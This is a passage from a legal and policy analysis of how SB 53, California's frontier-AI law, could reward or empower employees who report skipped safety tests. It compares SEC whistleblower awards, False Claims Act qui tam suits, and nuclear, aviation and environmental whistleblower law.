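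The shareholders in that case did not need the SEC's permission to sue. If an AI developer went public, its shareholders would therefore become a second group of private plaintiffs who could challenge false safety statements. Unlike the retaliation suit, their suit would depend on whether the statement was true. They would have to show financial loss, and because they would seek money, the court would not order the company to run the missing test. A company could also avoid liability to shareholders by telling investors that it does not always run its tests. That admission would not excuse a breach of SB 53, but it would give the attorney general evidence of one.

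### What a reward under SB 53 would pay

If California copied the SEC's programme without changing the figures, an informant could never earn an award for reporting a single violation of SB 53. The maximum penalty per violation is exactly $1 million, and the SEC pays only when sanctions exceed that amount. The engineer's company committed two violations, so a court could impose up to $2 million.

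| Penalties collected | Smallest award (10 per cent) | Largest award (30 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, one violation | None | None |
| $2 million, two violations | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| $10 million, ten violations | $1 million | $3 million |

Before the late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, a single violation could have produced an award of $1 million to $3 million. The amendments therefore reduced both the deterrent and most of the money from which the state could pay an informant.

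An award of $600,000 might still persuade the engineer to report. On the earlier figures, reporting has an expected cost of about $127,000 for her, so she would need a 21 per cent chance of the award to break even, before allowing for the years she would wait. Her senior colleague with $3 million of unvested stock faces an expected cost of $488,000 and would need an 81 per cent chance. No informant could be that confident, since the attorney general would first have to investigate, sue, win and collect.

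The award would also depend on which law the attorney general used. Bonta's suit against OpenAI does not claim SB 53's penalty, so an award based only on that penalty would pay nothing. Dodd-Frank lets an informant share in the money from "related actions" that other authorities bring on the same information. The same rule would not help here, because related actions include a state attorney general's criminal cases but not civil ones. California would need its own rule covering any recovery that a report made possible.

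A reward set as a percentage of penalties would give nothing to employees of smaller frontier developers, because SB 53 does not impose penalties on those companies. It would also give nothing to an employee who reported a catastrophic danger that broke no rule, since there would be no penalty to share. Such a reward would therefore steer employees away from these warnings and towards reports of paperwork breaches. A fixed payment for useful information would avoid this, but an official would have to decide what a warning was worth when no harm had followed.

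### Proposals to pay AI employees, and the objections

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would reward people who report illegal exports of advanced AI chips with 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. Rewards suit smuggling cases because the violation is clear and the fines can be large. The bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which concerns safety, would only protect whistleblowers from retaliation. *Certified Safe*, a plan for government approval of frontier models before release, likewise recommends "enhanced whistleblower protections" (*Certified Safe*, 2024).

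The strongest argument for going further comes from Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, who told Wang that large awards are the key to attracting high-level executives. The same reasoning applies to senior AI researchers, whose stock makes them the most expensive employees to persuade. Small awards would mostly attract people with little to lose, who may also know less.

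Companies would object that rewards produce weak tips, and the SEC's record partly supports them. Two people sent over 40 per cent of its tips in fiscal year 2025, and the agency barred five claimants for frivolous award claims. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) cites lawyers who say that artificial intelligence is now causing a surge of tips. But if a reward were limited to staff at the few companies SB 53 covers, the attorney general would receive far fewer than 27,000 tips a year, though he would need people able to judge the technical ones.

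Atkins's phrase "perverse incentives" suggests another worry, that an informant might let a violation grow to increase her award. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal year 2025. An AI model could go on sale during a delay of a few weeks, so a California programme would need a much shorter limit than a financial regulator does. A reward might also tempt an employee to bypass her manager, who could order the test the same day. The SEC's 120-day rule reduces this temptation but doesn't remove it, because a large penalty is less likely if the manager fixes the problem quickly.

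Money may also discourage some people who would have reported without it. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel tested this in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) by asking employees how they would respond to different kinds of misconduct and legal incentives. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a reward added little and a small one could be counterproductive. When they did not, they needed a reward to report, and larger sums worked better. Many safety researchers resemble the first group, since they joined their companies because they feared what AI could do. OpenAI or Anthropic could also more easily dismiss a paid informant's warning as self-interested. The second group may include the launch manager, the security engineer and the lawyer who approves the transparency report. These are also the employees whom SB 53's narrow definition is most likely to leave out.

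## The False Claims Act: suing in the government's name

The False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, lets a whistleblower go to court even if the government drops the case, which an SEC informant cannot do. She sues in the government's name, in what is called a qui tam action, and as the "relator" she receives a share of what the defendant pays. Congress passed the act in 1863 in response to fraud by defence contractors during the Civil War, according to the Justice Department's *The False Claims Act*. It raised the rewards in 1986, when the Senate committee behind the change argued that "only a coordinated effort of both the Government and the citizenry" would reduce fraud (U.S. Senate, 1986). Qui tam suits were once common, but Doyle's *Qui Tam* (2021), a report for Congress, finds them today only in this act and in federal laws that protect Native Americans.

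The act punishes anyone who knowingly presents a false claim for payment to the government, or knowingly uses a false statement that is material to such a claim. The defendant owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,000 to $29,000 (in 2025) for each false claim. The U.S. Code's *False claims* section defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a relator need not prove intent to defraud.

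### From the sealed complaint to the relator's share

Under Section 3730 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the relator files her complaint under seal, so the company does not learn of the suit, and gives the Justice Department substantially all her material evidence. The department has 60 days to investigate but can ask the court for more time, and the investigation often lasts years.

The department then decides whether to join. If it does, it runs the case and can settle over the relator's objection, as long as the court finds the settlement fair. If it declines, she may continue alone. The department has historically joined fewer than a quarter of the suits, so most relators face that choice.

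A relator who wins receives 15 to 25 per cent of the proceeds if the department joined and 25 to 30 per cent if it did not. The defendant also pays her legal fees. Her share falls to 10 per cent or less if the department joined and the case is based mainly on public information, and a court can cut it if she planned the fraud. A relator who continues alone with a clearly frivolous claim may have to pay the defendant's legal fees.

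Two further rules favour insiders who move quickly. Once someone has filed, only the government can bring a related suit on the same facts, so a colleague who files a month later gets nothing. Courts must also generally dismiss a suit that repeats allegations from the news media or a federal report, unless the relator is an original source of the information or the government opposes dismissal. The Midas Project, which built its accusation against OpenAI from the company's own publications, would struggle to qualify as an original source, while an engineer with first-hand knowledge of a missing test would have much less trouble.

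The government can also end a suit it declined to join. In *Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the department may step in later, for good cause, and have the case dismissed over the relator's objection. Judges must grant such a request in all but the most exceptional cases.

Brook Jackson's suit over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials shows how that power can affect a dispute about testing. Ventavia, which ran three of the trial sites, hired Jackson in September 2020. Over about two weeks she repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial protocol, and recommended pausing enrolment. She then reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia dismissed her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit".

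Jackson filed under seal in January 2021. The department declined to join, so she went on alone, arguing that the FDA would not have authorised the vaccine if it had known about the misconduct she alleged. The department then stepped in to end the case, arguing that her claims lacked merit and conflicted with public-health policy, and that the litigation would burden the agencies. The Fifth Circuit's *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C* (2026), a federal appeal ruling of 13 November, upheld the dismissal because "the claims remain the Government's to control", and no court tried the question of whether the trial data were sound.

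### The employee's own claim

Section 3730(h) lets an employee sue for retaliation whether or not she files a qui tam action. If she wins, she gets her job back, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses and her lawyers' fees. She has three years to sue and doesn't have to complain to an agency first. Contractors and agents can also sue, so a contract red-teamer who has no claim under SB 53 might have one under this section.

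The section protects an employee only if she acted to further a suit under the act or to stop violations of it, and her employer knew. The trial judge concluded that Jackson had also not adequately alleged either protected activity or Ventavia's knowledge of it, and the Fifth Circuit agreed that her claim failed. An engineer who complains only that a test is missing could lose in the same way, because a missing test is not in itself a fraud on the government. Her complaint would be stronger if it said that the company is billing a federal agency for a model it never tested. SB 53 does not require her to connect the missing test to fraud.

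### What the suits recover

Relators filed 1,297 qui tam actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, a record and 32 per cent more than the year before. The Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* break down the settlements and judgments as follows.

| | Fiscal year 2025 | October 1986 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam actions the government joined | $3.05 billion | $53.1 billion |
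| Qui tam actions the government declined | $2.29 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Cases without a relator | $1.55 billion | $24.7 billion |
| Total | $6.89 billion | $85.7 billion |
| Relators' shares | $330 million | $10.0 billion |

The 2025 figure for declined cases is misleading because more than four-fifths of it comes from two judgments, $1.6 billion against the drug company Janssen and $290 million against CVS Caremark, and both companies have appealed. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* attributes the fact that relators have so far received only 6.2 per cent of the year's qui tam recoveries to those appeals. Before 2025, cases the government had declined made up most qui tam suits but produced only about 10 per cent of the money. That could mean that the department is good at picking strong cases, or that relators cannot prove good cases without its investigators.

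Health care accounts for most of the money recovered, $5.7 billion in 2025. Defence, the field closest to an AI developer's federal work, is much smaller. Relators filed 41 defence suits in 2025, and those the government had declined to join brought in only $8 million. An engineer who sued alone over a military AI contract would have few successful examples to follow.

### Whether the reward brings employees forward

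The best-known evidence that the False Claims Act encourages employees to expose fraud is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010). It traces who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills and employees can therefore sue under the Act, compared with 14 per cent in industries where that route is mostly closed.

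The gap is large, and the timing of the rewards does not explain it, because Congress had strengthened them a decade before the study period began. But health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, since its detailed billing rules make fraud easier to recognise and prove. Health-care cases were also a small part of the sample. The study covers only frauds that somebody discovered. If employees in other industries expose fewer frauds because fewer come to light, the percentages understate the effect of the reward.

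The reward did not protect employees from retaliation. In 82 per cent of the cases where the economists could name the employee, she alleged that she had lost her job, quit under pressure or seen her duties change significantly.

Critics of qui tam worry most about weak suits. The economists found no evidence that stronger rewards led to more frivolous litigation, but their sample consisted of large and mostly serious cases, where nuisance suits were unlikely to appear. The Justice Department has complained of a different kind of abuse. An investment group called Venari Partners set up eleven companies, each to act as relator in its own suit against drug makers. The department investigated, concluded that the allegations lacked support, and asked the courts to dismiss the suits. One judge refused, but an appeals court ordered the dismissal in 2020. Venari's members were investors, not employees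 who had seen the conduct. A law that allowed only current and former staff to be relators would exclude such groups, along with all other outsiders.

### The constitutional challenge

Defendants also object, more basically, that Congress cannot let private people sue for the United States at all. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they had given Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The government declined to join. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case. She reasoned that a relator exercises the power of a federal officer and so must be appointed as the Constitution requires, which Zafirov had not been. No other federal court had struck down the qui tam provisions on these grounds.

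The Eleventh Circuit reversed the district judge on 1 September 2026 in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*. The court ruled that an officer must hold a continuing position and that a relator does not. A relator's role lasts for one case, she receives at most a single payment, and nobody can replace her if she gives up. The court contrasted her with an independent counsel, a special prosecutor whose successor takes over unfinished work.

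The trial judge must now decide two arguments that the ruling left open. One is that the Constitution vests executive power in the President alone, so Congress cannot give part of it to a private plaintiff. The other is that the President cannot "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed if he does not adequately control the people who enforce them. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that three Supreme Court justices have expressed interest in the question and that several Fifth Circuit judges want to revisit it. As of 10 November, every appeals court to decide the issue had upheld the provisions, according to Chenery's *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* (2026).

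A narrower challenge, aimed only at suits the government has declined to join, may matter more. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* reports that when the court heard Janssen's appeal, Judge Cindy Chung asked why the challengers had instead attacked the provisions as a whole. The court has since sent that case to mediation, so it may never rule. If another court accepted the narrower challenge, relators could still file, but their suits would end whenever the department declined to join. The qui tam action would then work much like the SEC's reward programme, because a relator could no longer proceed without the government.

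These arguments concern the President's powers under the federal Constitution, so they would not apply to a California law enforced in California's courts. A company could raise a similar argument under the state constitution, but in 2022 a California appeal court rejected such a challenge to employees' suits under the Private Attorneys General Act.

### When a safety assurance makes a claim false

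Skipping a safety test breaches the False Claims Act only if it makes a company's request for federal money false. The simplest case is an invoice that falsely certifies that the company ran every test the contract requires. An invoice can also be false because of what it leaves out, and a false promise that won a contract can make later invoices under that contract false.

The leading case on omissions arose from the treatment of Yarushka Rivera, a teenager, at a Massachusetts mental-health clinic where many of the staff lacked the required licences or supervision. She reacted badly to a drug prescribed there and later died of a seizure. Her mother and stepfather, who had never worked for the clinic, sued as relators. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, using codes for specific kinds of treatment and staff.

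In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a bill describing particular services can be false if the company conceals that it broke an important rule about them, because the omission makes the description a misleading half-truth. The breach must be material to the government's decision to pay, a standard the court called "demanding". An agency's statement that a rule is a condition of payment is relevant but not decisive. Minor breaches are not material, and it is not enough that the agency could have refused to pay. If the agency knew about such breaches and regularly paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the rule was not material.

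Suppose the engineer's company sells its model to a federal agency. Her case would be strongest if the agency had made the biological-weapon test a term of the contract and had refused to pay other suppliers who skipped it. If the contract only required the company to obey the law, the company would argue that the agency was buying a tool for summarising documents and never asked about biology. If the agency learned of the missing test and kept paying, she would probably lose. For the same reason, if federal agencies kept paying OpenAI in full after the July break-in became public, a relator would find it hard to prove that they cared about containment.

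A company could also argue that its framework was ambiguous, as OpenAI did when the Midas Project accused it. *SuperValu* (2023) weakens that defence, because the Supreme Court held that a defendant's own beliefs about its claims determine whether it acted knowingly. Internal messages showing that managers thought the test was mandatory would undermine a more convenient reading that their lawyers found later.

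No known False Claims Act case concerns an AI developer's safety assurances. The nearest official parallel is cybersecurity. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* lists contractors that knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements among its targets, and Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Holds That the False Claim Act's Qui Tam Provisions* describes the department as actively encouraging relators in that field. Three settlements come close to the engineer's situation:

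- Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misrepresented its compliance with security rules to win federal contracts. The government declined to join. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, during the trial, and Markus received $2.61 million.
- Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in 2025 over claims that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while assuring them that the software met security standards. The department's position was that the claims were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws.
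- eClinicalWorks, a maker of medical-records software, paid $155 million in 2017. According to the government, the company had passed a certification test by programming in only the drug codes that the test used.

These settlements show that the government will treat a false assurance about a product's safety features as fraud before anyone is hurt, but none of the companies admitted liability, so it is unclear what a court would decide. The eClinicalWorks case also resembles a known problem in AI, where developers can train a model to do well on a particular test without making it safer in use.

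For the False Claims Act to help much, federal buyers would have to write safety requirements into their contracts. The best-known federal contract condition on AI models instead covers truthfulness and ideological neutrality, which an order President Trump signed in July 2025 tells agencies to require of the language models they buy. A false assurance about neutrality could therefore be easier to sue over than one about biological weapons.

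The price of the contract also matters, because the act sets damages at three times the government's loss. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies a year of their products for $1. Triple damages on a $1 contract would not cover the cost of filing the complaint, so the relator would have to rely on the penalty for each false claim.

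### A relator's share under SB 53

If California added qui tam to SB 53, it could copy the percentages in the federal act or those in its own False Claims Act, which covers fraud on the state and pays relators more. Under the state act, they can receive up to 33 per cent if the attorney general joins the case and up to 50 per cent if he declines. The table applies both sets of percentages to SB 53's maximum penalty and compares the results with the payouts from a suit over a hypothetical $20 million federal contract, leaving out the federal act's penalties for each claim. In one version of that suit, the missing test made the model worth 10 per cent less to the agency. In the other, the agency persuades the court that it would never have bought the model and that it received nothing of value.

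| Recovery | Relator's share if the government joins | Relator's share if it declines |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation, federal percentages: $1 million | $150,000–$250,000 | $250,000–$300,000 |
| SB 53, one violation, California percentages: $1 million | $150,000–$330,000 | $250,000–$500,000 |
| SB 53, two violations, federal percentages: $2 million | $300,000–$500,000 | $500,000–$600,000 |
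| Federal contract, 10 per cent loss of value, trebled: $6 million | $900,000–$1.5 million | $1.5 million–$1.8 million |
| Federal contract, total loss of value, trebled: $60 million | $9 million–$15 million | $15 million–$18 million |

None of the SB 53 shares in the table would cover the $637,000 that the engineer's dismissal would leave uncompensated. Her share in even the modest federal loss case would, but only the share in the total loss case would cover the shortfall of her colleague with $3 million of unvested stock. The SB 53 shares also assume a victory and the maximum penalty, which a court might not impose.

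Another advantage of the federal act over SB 53 is that it applies to contractors of any size. A start-up too small to face SB 53's penalty would still owe treble damages on a federal contract it won with a false assurance.

California could let private people sue in its name even when the state has lost no money. Its insurance-fraud statute already does this for fraud on private insurers, and lets those who sue keep 30 to 50 per cent of the proceeds. Using such suits to enforce promises that companies write for themselves would be new.

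### What the state would give up

A breach of SB 53 now goes unpunished if the attorney general does nothing. If the Legislature followed the federal model, a relator's suit would go ahead unless he acted to stop it. He could still join, settle or ask a judge to dismiss, but he would have to do so in court and give reasons the relator could contest, as in Jackson's case. For supporters of citizen suits, this is the main attraction. The suit would also address the safety breach itself because, unlike an employee suing over retaliation, a relator would have to prove that the company skipped the test.

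The attorney general would lose control over which case comes first. SB 53 is new and vaguely worded, so the first judgments will decide what a framework obliges a company to do. The attorney general can wait for a clear breach with good evidence. A relator's lawyer has less incentive to wait, and a badly prepared suit could lead a court to rule that a framework's promises are too general to enforce. In practice, that ruling would bind the attorney general's later cases even if he had never joined the suit. He could prevent this by having weak suits dismissed early, if his office had the staff to recognise them.

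Because SB 53 leaves the content of a framework largely to companies, their lawyers would also press for vaguer wording if every specific commitment invited a suit by an employee with a financial stake in the outcome. This problem is smaller in fraud law, because the government writes most of the terms a contractor must meet. The attorney general can assure companies that he will not sue over an honest mistake in an ambitious framework, but he could not do so with much confidence if relators could also sue.

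The federal procedure would also work badly for a model that is already on sale. A sealed complaint protects the relator and lets investigators gather evidence before the company knows about the case, but Markus's complaint, filed in 2015, stayed secret until 2018. If the engineer told only the attorney general, the managers who could run the biological-weapon test might not hear of the problem for months, and, as with an SEC-style reward, she would have a financial reason not to tell them. California could shorten the seal to a few weeks and let the attorney general warn the company at once. It would also have to let the court order the missing test, because the model would still be untested even if a relator won everything in the table.

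## Nuclear, aviation and environmental law: employee protection with and without citizen suits

Several older safety laws protect employees who report dangers, but only some also let the public sue over the danger itself. Under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, a worker whose employer punishes her for reporting pollution has a claim against the employer, and her neighbours can sue the polluter. Nuclear law protects workers but only lets the public petition the regulator. Aviation law also protects workers but doesn't let the public sue to enforce its safety rules. If employee protection can take the place of citizen suits, we would expect it to have done so in nuclear power and aviation.

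### Pollution law has both

The Clean Water Act lets a citizen sue a company that exceeds the limits in its discharge permit, if the violation harms her interests. She must give the company, the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency 60 days' notice before suing, and she cannot sue if the government is already diligently prosecuting the violation. The court can order the company to comply, to pay penalties to the U.S. Treasury and to pay her legal fees. The Clean Air Act has a similar provision.

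*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) shows why a citizen might need this right. Laidlaw ran a hazardous-waste incinerator in South Carolina and discharged mercury into the North Tyger River. When environmental groups gave notice that they would sue, Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge found that the state had not prosecuted diligently and let the groups proceed. He found that Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times and imposed a $405,800 penalty. Laidlaw argued that it had since complied, but the Supreme Court held that the case could continue because penalties deter future violations.

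An employee's claim under the same act concerns her job. She has 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, which can order her employer to reinstate and compensate her. Joseph Guttman, who worked for a New Jersey sewage authority, lost his job after telling his managers that its system for charging industrial users was flawed. In *Passaic Valley Sewerage Commissioners v. Department of Labor* (1993), a case that began in 1985, an appeals court held that the act protects complaints made inside an organisation, even mistaken ones, if made in good faith. The Labor Department could remedy his dismissal but had no power to make the authority change its charges.

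The employee provision complements the citizen suit provision because it protects a worker who starts a proceeding under the act or testifies in one, including a neighbour's citizen suit. The groups that sued Laidlaw did not need an insider because permit holders must measure their discharges and file the results publicly. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a citizen suit under it would depend much more on employees.

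### Nuclear law has a petition instead

Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Employee protection*, forbids nuclear employers from punishing workers who report a violation to the employer, refuse to take part in an illegal practice or testify. A worker has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, and can go to federal court if the department has not reached a final decision within a year.

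The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has a rule against retaliation, 10 CFR 50.7. The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule, or suspend or revoke its licence, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The rule does not give the worker her job back, but it makes retaliation against her a safety violation. SB 53 has no equivalent, since the attorney general's penalty covers violations of the transparency chapter but not retaliation.

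The Atomic Energy Act has no citizen-suit provision, and it reserves court action over violations to the U.S. attorney general. Members of the public can request a hearing when a company applies for a licence or a licence amendment. Otherwise, they can petition the NRC under section 2.206 of its rules. *Review of the Regulations and Practice Governing Citizen Petitions* (Parler, 1993) described these petitions as the primary method for raising a safety problem at a licensed plant.

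A petitioner has little recourse if the NRC refuses. The Fourth Circuit's *Wells Eddleman v. Nuclear Regulatory Comm'n* (1987) rejected petitioners' claim to a hearing. When the Massachusetts Public Interest Research Group challenged the NRC's refusal to act against the utility Boston Edison, another appeals court held that judges could not review the refusal, according to the case database Go Syfert. On paper, nuclear law resembles SB 53 because it protects employees and leaves enforcement to public officials.

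### Millstone

George Galatis was an engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran three reactors at its Millstone plant in Connecticut. He noticed an error in a safety report on Unit 1's cooling systems. The company was supposed to show that the plant could cope if its most important cooling system failed, but it had studied the loss of a much less critical one. If the main system failed while all the reactor's fuel was in the storage pool, the backups might not handle the heat. The NRC had not noticed the error, according to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*. Galatis pressed his managers about the pool. He knew he risked retaliation, because he had watched the company harass a colleague, Paul Blanch, who had reported faulty safety instruments.

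In August 1995 Galatis and a citizens' group, We the People, filed a petition under section 2.206. They alleged that the company had knowingly violated Unit 1's licence for about 20 years, and asked the NRC to refuse a pending amendment that would let the company routinely move all the fuel into the pool. The NRC's staff did their own analysis, held a public meeting near the plant and approved the amendment in November (Taylor 1996, *Staff Actions Regarding Operation of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 1*).

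But the petition also led the NRC's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, to investigate. In December he reported that past refuelling might have violated the licence. The NRC sent more staff to Millstone, demanded a sworn account of how the company would comply, and began a review of how both the company and the NRC had handled employees' concerns. Time put Galatis on its cover in March 1996. By August all three reactors were shut down, and the NRC would not let them restart until the company showed they conformed to their licences.

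Retaliation claims meanwhile went through a separate system. Adam McNiece, a radiation-safety technician who worked for a contractor at the plant, had raised concerns with managers and the NRC. In December 1995 a Labor Department judge found that Northeast and the contractor had discriminated against him for doing so. The NRC adopted that finding and proposed a $100,000 fine, twice the base amount, because Northeast had neither identified the violation itself nor acted quickly to correct its treatment of employees. The NRC's *EA-96-059* (1996) notes that this followed two other fines for discrimination since May 1993. Northeast denied the finding and asked the judge to reconsider it.

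The review reported in September 1996 that employees had taken an average of 42 allegations a year to the NRC, a sign that the company's own channels did not work. Managers tended to punish people who raised concerns, and some employees appeared reluctant to identify safety problems. That October, the NRC's *EA-96-439* (1996) therefore ordered the company to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns before restarting any reactor, and to hire an outside organisation, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan.

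The company hired Little Harbor Consultants. To discourage flattering reports, the consultant's contract barred it from further work for the company until 12 months after the order ended, according to Travers (1999), *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight*. Little Harbor monitored the company's investigations and reported every quarter. The company restarted Unit 3 in July 1998 and Unit 2 in May 1999, and closed Unit 1 permanently.

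The oversight did not immediately end retaliation. In March 1999 the NRC proposed an $88,000 penalty over the dismissal of contract workers in the department responsible for motor-operated valves. The dismissals took place while the order was in force, and the company reported them itself.

The largest sanctions concerned the plant and false records. In December 1997, after more than a year of inspections, the NRC proposed a $2.1 million penalty, mainly for poor engineering and failure to correct known problems. The company's staff had already identified many of those problems, according to the NRC's *EA-96-034* (1997). In September 1999 the company pleaded guilty to six violations of the Clean Water Act and 19 of the Atomic Energy Act, the latter over false information about the qualifications of trainee operators. It agreed to pay $10 million. Citizens could have sued over the water pollution,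 but not over the operators' records or the fuel pool.

The NRC (1999) gave its final answer to Galatis's petition in July 1999, four years after he filed it. It explained that it had issued a violation notice without a fine because the company had already addressed the basic cause in response to the December 1997 penalty. It saw no need to act on his request to revoke Unit 1's licence, because the company had closed the unit.

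The retaliation claims produced fines for mistreating workers and helped justify outside oversight. Galatis's report prompted the investigation that exposed wider failures, and NRC inspectors established what those failures were. Employees had been writing to the NRC for years before 1995, but his report probably had more effect because he made it publicly, with a citizens' group, and because an Inspector General and a national magazine then examined the regulator as well as the company. The public was involved even though it had no right to sue.

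### Aviation and Boeing

A federal law called AIR21 has protected airline employees who report safety violations since 2000. Since 2020 it has also expressly covered employees of aircraft manufacturers. Employees have 90 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles the safety allegation separately. Unlike nuclear workers, employees covered by AIR21 cannot take a delayed case to federal court. The federal AI whistleblower bill would adopt AIR21's procedure but add that option.

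Private enforcement of aviation safety is limited. Anyone may complain to the FAA, but courts have generally refused to let private plaintiffs sue to enforce its safety rules. Passengers and bereaved families can claim damages after an accident. Shareholders can sue directors for neglecting safety. One such suit, over two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise and an ombudsperson for employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The shareholders' suit thus improved protection for employees, but only after the crashes had killed 346 people.

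John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. After complaining that the factory broke its own procedures, he left in 2017 and filed an AIR21 complaint that year, alleging that managers had harassed him for his reports. A Labor Department judge refused Boeing's request to dismiss the case, finding that Barnett had adequately alleged a pattern of retaliation (Fortune (2024)). After seven years the case had still not had a hearing, according to Whistleblower Network News, which blames such delays on understaffing at the department.

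In March 2024 Barnett testified under oath for two days and took his own life before the questioning was finished. His family sued, saying Boeing's treatment of him had caused his death. In September 2025 the two sides agreed to settle the family's suit and Barnett's retaliation claim together. Boeing would pay at least $50,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing to Pay $50,000 Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025). AVweb's *Boeing Reaches $50K Deal in Whistleblower Case* reports that Boeing denied responsibility for his death and said it had already reviewed the issues he raised.

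The retaliation claim produced no finding about the 787, but it did produce testimony, which his lawyers made public in April 2024. Fortune (2024) argued that this lengthy account of alleged safety violations mattered more than any damages Boeing might pay. His reports also had some direct effect. According to the BBC (2019), the FAA upheld part of his account in 2017, finding that the factory had lost track of at least 53 substandard parts, and ordered Boeing to act.

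Other employees at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems went first to their managers and then to regulators, according to their lawyer (Fortune, 2024). Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Spirit, reported wrongly drilled holes in a part of the 737 MAX and lost his job in April 2023. Boeing disclosed the defect a few months later. Dean filed an AIR21 complaint and gave evidence in a shareholders' suit against Spirit, but he died of an infection in 2024 before either case ended.

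The FAA imposed its toughest recent measure against Boeing, a limit on 737 production, in response to an accident rather than an employee's report. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight, and accident investigators traced the failure to missing bolts. Whistleblowers had given warnings before the accident, but the FAA did not act as firmly on them.

### How employees' complaints have ended

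The table totals OSHA's published decisions on these complaints from October 2017 to September 2023. The environmental column combines six statutes, including the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act.

| Outcome | Aviation (AIR21) | Nuclear (section 211) | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found for the employee | 13 (3%) | 2 (1%) | 11 (4%) |
| Settled | 81 (17%) | 43 (27%) | 59 (21%) |
| Dismissed | 330 (68%) | 91 (57%) | 173 (62%) |
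| Withdrawn | 60 (12%) | 17 (11%) | 35 (13%) |
| Moved to federal court | 0 | 6 (4%) | 0 |
| Total | 484 | 159 | 278 |

Investigators find for the employee about as rarely as Moberly found they did in the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley, though either side can ask for a hearing before a judge. Most employees who obtained something did so by settling, and nuclear workers settled most often. This may be because the NRC can fine an employer that retaliates, so a finding against the company can cost it more than the damages, but there are too few cases to be sure.

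New nuclear complaints fell from 31 in the first of these years to 13 in the last, perhaps because employers treat workers better or because workers have lost faith in the process. A Labor Department budget proposal would move most of these cases from OSHA to a new office, according to JD Supra.

### The case for relying on employees

The best reason to rely on employees is that they know things outsiders do not. Galatis could see that a report the NRC had accepted was worthless because he understood both the plant and the paperwork. A skipped test at an AI company leaves even less for an outsider to find. But employees need not be the only possible plaintiffs, because an insider can give evidence in someone else's suit, as Dean did for Spirit's shareholders. Employees can also get used to a bad practice. People inside Millstone knew about Unit 1's refuelling practices, which by the petitioners'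 account had broken the licence for two decades before anyone forced action.

Employees can also report a danger without publishing it. An engineer can tell the attorney general how a model helps someone make a weapon, while a citizen suit might expose the same details to opposing lawyers, experts and journalists. Such exposure is a serious concern for biological risks. The NRC publishes its correspondence about violations but tells companies to leave proprietary and security information out of their replies. A California court hearing a citizen suit could similarly protect sensitive details by sealing evidence and limiting who sees it, though this would cause some delay.

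Companies also prefer employee suits because they should produce fewer speculative claims. An employee must have been punished, and her lawyer will want evidence of it, whereas a citizen group could sue over a vague sentence in a published framework. Environmental law limits citizen suits by imposing a notice period and sending penalties to the Treasury. Those limits work less well when the rule is unclear, and a frontier AI framework is usually less precise than a mercury limit. But restricting suits to employees doesn't reliably filter out weak claims either, since OSHA dismissed well over half of the employee claims in the table.

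### The case against

Very few people are in a position to make the reports. Tens of thousands of people work at American nuclear plants, and they brought only 106 new section 211 complaints in six years. The covered employees at fewer than ten AI companies would probably bring far fewer. The number of complaints would matter little if one good report were enough, as Galatis's nearly was, but that depends on the agency that receives it. The NRC had been receiving dozens of allegations a year from Millstone without getting the plant's problems fixed.

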